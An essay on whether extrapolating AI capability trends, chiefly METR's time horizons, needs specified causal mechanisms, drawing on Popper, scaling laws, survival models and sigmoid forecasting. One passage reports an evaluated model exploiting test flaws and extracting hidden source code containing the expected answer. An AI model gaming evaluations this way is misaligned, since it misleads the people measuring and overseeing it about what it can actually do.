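# Whether extrapolating AI capability trends requires specified bottleneck mechanisms

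## Two demands made of forecasts about AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress often start from a trend in some measured quantity, such as the length of task that AI models can complete. The forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last one, which is called extrapolation. Several of the best-known AI trends have grown exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each equal period, so extending them by only a few years gives very large numbers. How far to believe those numbers is one of the main disagreements about how soon AI systems will match human experts.

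A typical exchange took place in November 2026 between the commentator Richard Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, and a critic writing as Mouthy Infidel. Replying to Hanania, the critic pointed to several measures of AI capability that had grown exponentially in recent years and concluded that "extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines", meaning that few years remain until human-level AI. Hanania quotes this conclusion in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*.

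The usual answer to this kind of argument is that exponential growth always reaches a limit eventually, and the curve turns out to have been the early part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. The writer Scott Alexander has devoted an essay to this answer. Forecasters who extrapolate tend to grant the point and ask what will end this particular exponential, and when. Their critics can ask in return what will keep the growth going, since a trend line alone doesn't show what causes it.

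Each side asks the other for a mechanism, which means asking them to describe the causes of the trend well enough to say how the trend would change if those causes changed.

(a) Whoever predicts a slowdown must name what will cause it.

(b) Whoever predicts continuation must name what will sustain it.

Both demands can be met, at least in form. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, meets the first. It forecasts growth in models' time horizons. The nonprofit METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Horizons had been growing unusually fast, which the post attributed to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. AI companies had been expanding this training from a small base. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their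 spending on computing power, they can no longer multiply it cheaply, so the post's best guess was that growth would return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. The forecast may prove wrong, but it can be tested because it specifies a cause, a date and the size of the slowdown.

Demand (b) got an unusually direct answer in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and they attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. They also saw no major bottleneck over the next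 twelve months in algorithms, computing power or data. (A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity slows the output even when everything else keeps growing.)

This is the right kind of answer because it gives a cause and checks the inputs that the cause needs, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. METR had little confidence in the twelve-month judgement because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders have to take METR's word for the mechanism and cannot test it.

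### Three claims inside "it can't go on forever"

People use the sigmoid answer to make three different claims. The first is that the trend will end eventually. The second is that it will end by a given date, say before 2028. The third is that it will end before AI reaches a given level of capability, such as being able to carry out a month-long research project by itself.

Hardly anyone disputes the first demand, and it is the only one of the two that the claim "all exponentials become sigmoids" supports. Little follows from this demand, as a small example shows.

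Suppose that AI systems can handle one-hour tasks today and that this length doubles every four months. Four months is then the doubling time, and in exponential growth it stays the same however large the quantity becomes. A logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, starts out the same way but has a ceiling. Its equation is

growth per month = r × L × (1 − L/K)

where L is the current length, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. The bracket is the damping term. While L is a tiny fraction of K the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is exponential for all practical purposes. When L reaches half of K the curve is at its inflection point, the moment when absolute growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours the two curves run as follows.

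| Months from now | Exponential (hours) | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 32 | 31 |
| 28 | 128 | 114 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 970 |

Suppose the level of interest is 167 hours, roughly a working month. The exponential reaches it after about 29.5 months and the logistic curve after about 30.6. A critic who insisted that the growth was sigmoidal would have been right, but the correction would have changed the forecast by only about one month. If the ceiling is 100 hours instead, the logistic curve never reaches 167. The size of the correction therefore depends on the ceiling, K, which can't be inferred from the general fact that exponentials end.

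Predicting when a trend will end also doesn't settle what level capabilities will reach. Growth could stop in 2027 after passing the level that matters, or it could slow down without stopping. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown, with the doubling time returning from about 3.5 months to about 7. On that forecast, the fast trend ends by a stated date, but horizons keep growing exponentially and eventually pass every level, only later. It estimated that two years at the faster pace would still leave models with horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have had. Anyone who cites this forecast as a reason to expect a low ceiling has therefore misread it.

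### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these arguments centre on the trend in time horizon, a measure METR introduced in March 2025. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

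An AI agent, which is a model with tools that can act over many steps, then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. Success is close to certain on very short tasks and rarer on longer ones. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is logistic, but it describes how a single model's success varies with task length, so its shape doesn't indicate whether progress over the years is levelling off.

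METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and models usually finish much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than someone who already knows the code.

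In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The values that METR (2026) published with it include these:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
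| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The last rows are probably a little high, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) repeats that figure. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

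The growth rate depends a good deal on the starting date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. Five doublings would extend Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 320 minutes to a working month. That would happen in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, or in February 2027 if each takes 89. Two people can therefore both extrapolate the METR trend and disagree by a year and a half before either has made any claim about bottlenecks.

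Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, METR measured a doubling time of 109 days with the older set of tasks and 89 days with the new one. It attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise in the runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The newer trend also rests on fewer models, and METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In a note published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors passes on a colleague's worry that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The same author stands by the long-run slope, with good reason. Horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019, so an error of a factor of two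 or three in any single value barely changes the slope over the whole period, though it has a much larger effect on a slope fitted to two years of data.

### Where the measurements run out

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page on May 8, 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest ones, and the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The notice describes a limit of METR's tasks and is not evidence about the models' capabilities. A METR employee guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on this kind of software task would pass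 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks fast enough to check.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs.

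METR published a new round of measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are far longer than any in the old set, and some are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

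Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a second measure, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability scale without relying on human task times. The best score on the index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

The second measure makes it less likely that the acceleration is an artifact of METR's tasks, although METR's own series shows a smaller and later change, of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared at about the same time as the acceleration, as did heavier use of reinforcement learning. By Epoch's figures, the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for models without such reasoning. These developments are a candidate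 for the mechanism that demand (b) requires, though the figures establish only that they coincided with the acceleration. The shape of a trend also depends partly on the scale. The index has been rising linearly over much the same period in which METR's horizons rose exponentially, so "every exponential ends" does not obviously apply to it.

Some of the sharpest criticism in late 2026 concerns whether benchmark trends reflect real work, rather than the shape of the curve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He finds that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than the charts imply, and that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. In Epoch's own trial, described in *How good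 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This matters most for the third claim, that progress will end below a given level. A level of capability has to be measured on some scale, and 167 hours on METR's software tasks is a different level from a month of a researcher's ordinary work. The benchmark trend could therefore continue for years without refuting a prediction that AI will stall before it can do a month of that work.

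## Trends, laws and mechanisms

METR's doubling times describe a trend, which is a regular change in a measured quantity over time, stated without its causes. A mechanism is the set of causes behind a trend. A law states what happens whenever certain conditions hold. For example, at constant temperature, doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume. People easily confuse the three, partly because engineers and economists call some of their more regular trends laws. The best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, though no principle of physics required it to.

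### Popper on trends and their conditions

The philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked this confusion in sections 27 and 28 of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His opponents were the historicists, among whom he counted Marx and John Stuart Mill. He took them to believe that history follows laws of development, and that anyone who knows these laws can foresee history's course.

His argument starts from how scientists test laws. A law covers many cases, so a new case can contradict it. The evolution of life on earth, or of human society, has happened only once. A description of it is therefore "only a single historical statement" (reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*), and no one can check it against a second run.

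Popper then argues that explaining an event takes both a law and initial conditions. To explain why a thread snapped, for example, we need the law that threads of this structure break under any weight above one pound, and the initial conditions that this was such a thread and that somebody hung two pounds on it. Nobody could deduce from the law alone that a thread would break. Similarly, laws produce a trend only while certain conditions last, and when those conditions change, the trend stops even though the laws still hold. Popper accepts that people can explain trends, but "their persistence depends on the persistence of certain specific initial conditions". He thinks the historicists' error was to believe in "absolute trends", which don't depend on any conditions.

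Marx, for example, saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper remarks that this trend would be unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. To find the conditions a trend depends on, a forecaster has to keep imagining circumstances in which it would disappear. Popper thought historicists were bad at this, and the "poverty" in the title of *The Poverty of Historicism* refers to this failure of imagination.

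Popper explains the apparent counterexample of eclipses, which astronomers predict unconditionally centuries ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argues that astronomers combine laws with the knowledge that the relevant conditions will hold. They can know this because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, whereas modern society is none of these.

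Popper's argument implies that anyone who extends METR's trend to 2028 is also predicting that the conditions behind it will last until then, whether or not they can name them. The encyclopedia's summary of his view, that nobody can base a prediction on a trend, conditional or otherwise, is too strong if read as a ban, and Popper himself granted that observing trends has practical uses. Sceptics can't use the argument to predict when the trend will end either, because it leaves open which conditions matter and how long they will last.

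Popper also argued that scientists cannot scientifically predict their own future discoveries and that, since knowledge shapes history, nobody can predict history. This seems a stronger objection to AI forecasts than his other argument, because AI progress consists largely of discoveries. But it only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, which leaves room for a steady rate of discovery. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, and a forecaster might likewise estimate how fast costs will fall without knowing which inventions will lower them. According to the encyclopedia, Hudelson objected to Popper's broader case in 1980, arguing that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible or unknowable.

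### Steel on extrapolating to what nobody can observe

If trends last only as long as their conditions, a forecaster needs some way to check whether those conditions will hold in a future that can't yet be observed. The philosopher Daniel Steel worked on a problem of the same form in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), but he extrapolated from one population to another, such as from rats to humans, rather than from the past to the future.

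The easiest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that this policy is most permissive where people know least, since someone who knows little about either rats or humans will know of no relevant difference between them. A stricter policy would require evidence that the same mechanism operates in both, but if researchers already knew the mechanism in humans, they wouldn't need to study rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

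Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a substance that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. The early stage of its metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans, but at a later stage mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole path from aflatoxin to cancer in a living person.

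This applies to forecasts by analogy, but the case is weaker in one respect. Researchers can study human cells in a dish today, but forecasters cannot observe 2028. They can, however, inspect the early stages of causal chains already under way, such as data centres under construction or training methods on trial. The METR researchers at Anthropic did roughly this when they looked for bottlenecks in the year ahead. Such a check covers about the same period as the plans and commitments it examines.

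Steel also describes interventions that change the causal structure itself. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first nearly everyone gained. But two crops a year had to be harvested quickly, so landowners rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Wages for the poorest villagers fell, and landowners stopped providing the feasts and bonuses that had kept their workers loyal. A correct account of the old village economy would not have predicted these changes. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, connects the point to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that a model can make good short-term forecasts and still fail once a policy changes how people make decisions.

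A good recent record therefore doesn't show that a trend will continue after a change in what produces it. In AI, such a change could speed up progress or slow it down. Reinforcement learning may have been such a change, and AI systems that do AI research may be another.

Russo questions how far Steel's method goes. Several mechanisms can generate the same data, so matching outcomes aren't enough to identify which one is at work. Doctors also apply the results of randomised drug trials to the wider population without comparing mechanisms. Extrapolation can therefore sometimes succeed without knowledge of the mechanism. That knowledge matters most when there is reason to suspect that the target differs from the cases already studied.

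### Moore's law, Wright's law and the learning behind them

Between a bare trend and a full mechanism there are intermediate layers, and computer chips show them well. In its cost version, Moore's law relates the price of a transistor to the date: it halves every year or two. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, meaning the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, found in 1936 that each doubling of that total cut the labour needed per aircraft by about 20%. As a formula,

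cost = C × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where C is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast producers learn. A relation of this form is a power law: multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor.

If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially over time at the rate w × g, so Moore's law follows from Wright's. Wright's law also predicts how the fall in cost would change if production changed, which can't be worked out from a curve of cost against date alone. Take a product whose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production doubles every year, the cost halves in about 3.1 years. If a slump stretches the doubling time to three years, the cost takes about 9.3 years to halve.

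Using production to forecast costs helps only if rising production causes costs to fall. Causation also runs the other way, because cheaper products sell better and so falling costs raise production. If costs had been falling because of advances in other industries, a slump in production would not slow the decline. As long as production and costs both change exponentially, past data fit either explanation, and forecasts based on production and on time have been almost equally accurate.

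*Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) models the learning behind Wright's law. It treats a technology as a set of components that affect one another's cost. Engineers change a cluster of connected components at random and keep the change only if the cluster gets cheaper. Costs then fall as a power law of the number of attempts, the same form Wright found. The exponent, w, depends on how hard it is to find better components and on how many others each component is connected to, and a few highly connected components can become bottlenecks. A forecaster who trusts the model can predict that w will change after a redesign that separates the components, which neither Moore's nor Wright's law would predict. Knowledge of physics similarly helps a forecaster predict limits to the trend in chips. Manufacturers made transistors cheaper largely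 by making them smaller, and they can't make them smaller than an atom, however many they have produced.

### Scaling laws

The closest thing to Wright's law in AI is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or computing power. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error of language models fell as a power law in each of these. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the form that most people now use:

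L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants did not fit the data. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

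The formula shows what happens when one input grows and another doesn't. Hoffmann's team trained a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is 1.82 for E, plus 0.08 for limited size, plus 0.075 for limited data. Ten times as much data would shrink the last term to about 0.03. Even infinite data could remove only that 0.03. The 0.08 from limited size would remain, so model size is a bottleneck in the exact sense, and the formula gives the size of its effect.

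Scaling laws also have better evidence of causation than Wright's law does. Researchers choose the model size (N) and the amount of data (D) before training, so they can test whether these inputs drive the result. The experiments can still mislead. Kaplan's fits implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and attributed part of the difference to Kaplan's use of the same training schedule for every model. They tested this conclusion with Chinchilla, which outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same computing power and far less data. A developer could not have learned to change the balance between model size and data from a trend of loss against date.

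*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers one explanation for why the error follows a power law. It supposes that predicting text draws on a huge number of separate skills, and that how often a skill is needed falls as a power law from the most common skill to the rarest. Models learn the common skills first. A larger model has room for more skills, and more data gives it enough examples to learn rarer ones. The remaining error comes from skills the model hasn't learned yet, and adding up their frequencies gives a power law.

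Unlike the formula alone, the theory predicts how the two exponents are related: b should equal a/(1 + a). If a is 0.348, b should be about 0.26, well below the 0.366 in the corrected fit. Hoffmann's original constants, 0.34 and 0.28, matched the theory much better. So either the simple version of the theory is wrong in its details or the fits are less precise than they look. The theory also assumes that how often skills are needed follows a power law, but doesn't explain why.

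### Ord's half-life model

A model's loss doesn't directly measure how long a task it can complete. To connect the two, a forecaster needs an explanation of why models fail more often at longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed one from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

Its central quantity is the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Ord counts in human minutes, as METR does. In the simplest case the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

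S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. Since half of all attempts succeed at length h, the half-life is the same thing as METR's 50% time horizon. This pattern would arise if a task were a chain of many small subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, and if failing one meant failing the whole.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

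The model explains why METR found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days). If the hazard rate halves every seven months, horizons at every success rate double every seven months.

Human performance didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the difference might arise because METR's human data mix people of different ability. The success rate of such a mixture falls more slowly than any single half-life would predict, even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

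In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes during a task. At k = 1 it stays constant, and below 1 it declines, so that an agent which has survived the beginning becomes less likely to fail. Every model had a k below 1. Hamilton puts the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6. For humans k was about 0.37. With the same 50% horizon for all three, the curves give these success rates:

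| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A declining hazard means higher odds of success on very long tasks and lower odds on short ones. The last row also accounts for the human result at 12 hours, which is eight times the human 50% horizon.

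It is less clear whether the decline reveals anything about how agents work. The hazard might fall because agents recover from errors. Or, as Ord suggested in 2025, some tasks might be harder per minute than others, and averaging over them would produce the same declining curve even if the hazard stayed constant within each task. The choice of curve is also unsettled. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that each was the better fit for seven models. Yet Ord estimates that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Russo's concern that several mechanisms can produce the same data applies here.

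The part of the half-life model that matters for explaining the trend still holds. Hamilton found no relation between k and model size. Progress came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the hazard at every point in a task. If k stays constant, horizons at all success rates still grow in proportion. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human k, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, but its estimated k was close to those of other models. He suspects noise, which is plausible with so few long tasks.

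### Sourbut's account of why horizons rise

The half-life model explains why horizons double when the hazard halves, but not why the hazard should keep halving. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, very tentatively proposes an answer in four steps.

1. The length of a task is a rough stand-in for the number of distinct things that someone has to get right in order to finish it.

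2. If an agent fails any given subtask with probability P, it completes a task of n subtasks with probability (1 − P)^n. At P = 2%, its chance drops to half at about 34 subtasks.

3. When P is small, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/P subtasks. An exponentially growing horizon is therefore the same thing as an exponentially shrinking P.

4. P shrinks because training data grows. A model that has seen many similar subtasks rarely goes far wrong, while one that has seen a few vaguely similar ones often stalls. Developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially, so P falls as a power law in data.

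Sourbut compares the gain in understanding to the move from Moore's law to Wright's, because data takes the place of the date.

Ord treats failures as random slips, like the decay of an atom, while Sourbut takes P to be mostly the share of subtasks that the agent doesn't yet know how to do. METR's repeated runs favour Sourbut's view. On about two thirds of the tasks near its limit, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would all come out the same way on only one task in 32. Failure evidently depends heavily on the task, though the mixed results on the remaining third leave some room for chance.

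Step 4 has the weakest support. Daniel Eth has argued more generally, in a thread that Noosphere89 reposted on LessWrong, that technological outputs tend to follow a power law in their inputs, so exponential inputs yield exponential horizons. That may be right, but the METR trend is not evidence for it, because any two quantities that have both grown exponentially will fit a power law, whether or not one causes the other. The number of data centres or the salaries of AI researchers would also fit. Evidence for step 4 has to come from controlled experiments like those behind the scaling laws, or from a period in which the growth rate of inputs changes.

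A worked illustration shows what the account would predict in that case. Suppose that horizons have been growing 8-fold a year, a doubling every four months, while the relevant inputs grew 10-fold. The exponent is then log 8/log 10, or about 0.9. Sourbut thinks that developers' spending of computing power on practice tasks may now be growing by about 10 times a year, that growth could fall back to about 4 times as early as 2026, and that it would later approach the 1.5 times or so by which hardware improves. With the exponent fixed, the results are these:

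| Growth of inputs per year | Growth of horizons per year | Doubling time | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 8× | 4 months | 1.7 years |
| 4× | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 23 months | 9.5 years |

Growth remains exponential in every row, with no ceiling, but reaching the same level takes under two years in the first row and nearly ten in the last.

The exponent has a little support. METR measured growth of about 3.6 times a year over the whole period since 2019. If inputs grew about 4-fold a year for most of that time, the exponent is 0.92, almost the same. The comparison is loose because the 4-fold figure describes computing power in general, while the 10-fold figure describes only the part that goes into practice.

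The scaling-law constants suggest the opposite. Ten times the data cuts the data term in the loss by a factor of 2.3. To lengthen horizons 8-fold with a constant hazard, it would have to cut the failure rate per subtask by a factor of 8. If the hazard declines during the task, with k = 0.6, it needs to be cut only by a factor of 3.5, but that is still more than 2.3. Perhaps failures on subtasks fall faster than errors in predicting words, or perhaps something besides inputs has been lengthening horizons.

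The second possibility would change the forecast considerably. Suppose that better algorithms alone doubled horizons every year, so that inputs accounted for only 4× of the 8× and their exponent dropped to 0.6. If algorithms kept improving at that pace, input growth of 4× a year would give a doubling time of 5.4 months, and growth of 1.5× would give about 9 months instead of 23. To use the model, a forecaster therefore has to specify how much of past progress came from inputs, which can't be determined from the horizon data.

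### What would refute the account

The most direct test is a change in how fast inputs grow. If growth in developers' spending on practice slowed from 10× to 4× a year and the doubling time stayed at four months, the simple version would be wrong. It would also be wrong if horizons grew faster while inputs grew as before. Something like this may already have happened at Anthropic, where METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the recent speed-up. That counts against any version in which computing power is the only input. A defender could answer that Anthropic's AI systems had been producing more or better practice tasks, so the relevant data did grow faster. This answer is credible only if someone can measure those data separately, because if "relevant data" just means whatever made the model better, no result could contradict the account.

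Transfer between fields offers a second test of the data explanation. Sourbut infers that huge amounts of practice in software and mathematics won't help much with medical discovery, robotics or dealing with people, because those fields need examples of their own. A large jump in capability in one of them without much new data from that field would be strong evidence against the explanation.

Models do better when they reason for longer before answering, even without further training. Sourbut admits that the account doesn't straightforwardly cover this, and guesses that extra reasoning helps with borderline subtasks that a model would sometimes fail with less reasoning. Horizons can therefore rise with the computing power spent on each answer, which is a separate input and needs its own exponent.

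The first step can also fail, because in some fields the length of a task doesn't predict its difficulty well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded from its main analysis benchmarks where human time and success were too weakly related for a time horizon to mean much. For such tasks, estimating the number of subtasks from task length explains little, and a forecaster who applies the exponent from software tasks is again relying on simple induction.

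## Why early data cannot show where a curve bends

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data show how fast something grows at first but contain very little information about what will slow it down. A forecaster who doesn't trust any account of the mechanism is therefore unlikely to learn from METR's data whether AI progress will level off, even with a careful fit and even if the data already contain the first signs of it.

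### Growth and damping

Sandberg and colleagues describe every sigmoid with one equation:

y' = k × H(y) × y

Here y is the measured quantity, y' is its growth per unit of time, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling (K in the earlier example). The damping term, H(y), falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches L. For the logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L.

An epidemic illustrates H. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a forum post that preceded the paper, describes a population in which everyone meets the same number of people at random. While the disease is rare, nearly everyone an infected person meets can still catch it, so H is close to 1. Once half the population has had it, half of those meetings can no longer spread it, so the growth rate is half what it was at the start.

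Rearranging the equation gives H(y) = y'/(k × y), so the damping term is the current growth rate as a fraction of the original one. The ceiling is the level at which H reaches 0, and the inflection point is the level at which H(y) × y peaks. Researchers can measure the damping at any level the quantity has already reached, but a forecast needs its value at higher levels. For example, they can measure the damping at 12 hours using models with horizons of up to 12 hours, but they can infer the damping at 100 hours from those measurements only if it follows a known pattern.

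To show how badly this can go, Sandberg and colleagues use the damping term

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

As long as y is below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H stays at 1 and growth is exponential. Once y passes L/2, H falls linearly to 0 as y approaches L, and absolute growth slows. Suppose two such curves start at one hour and grow at the same rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 100,000. They pass 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours at the same times. They start to diverge only at 50 hours, where the lower curve reaches its inflection point and the higher one still has about ten doublings of exponential growth left.

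Nobody could use data below 50 hours to tell these curves apart, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. Statisticians call such a ceiling unidentifiable, because different values of it predict the same observations.

Damping this abrupt is an idealisation, but milder versions are common. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). Most of the large group was immune in the first epidemic, while in the second none of it was immune but its members took ten days to become infectious. The two case counts were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged enormously. New products pose the same problem if the first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, because nobody can tell from their purchases how many others will follow.

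Even data that reach the inflection point may not be enough to determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues draw curves that coincide up to that point and then level off at 1.3 to 2 times the height reached there, depending on how steeply the damping sets in afterwards.

### When the curve is known to be logistic

A forecaster who knows that the curve is logistic could, in principle, work out where it bends from early data. The damping grows in proportion to y from the beginning, so three perfect measurements would determine the growth rate, the ceiling and the timing. But real measurements contain errors, which hide the damping's early effect because it is so small.

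METR's figures show how small the early slowdown on a logistic curve is. The growth rate on such a curve is proportional to 1 − y/L, where y is the current level and L is the ceiling, so the doubling time is the original doubling time divided by (1 − y/L). Suppose horizons started out doubling every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, and have now reached 20% of their ceiling. The doubling time would now be 131/0.8, or about 164 days, which is just outside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure.

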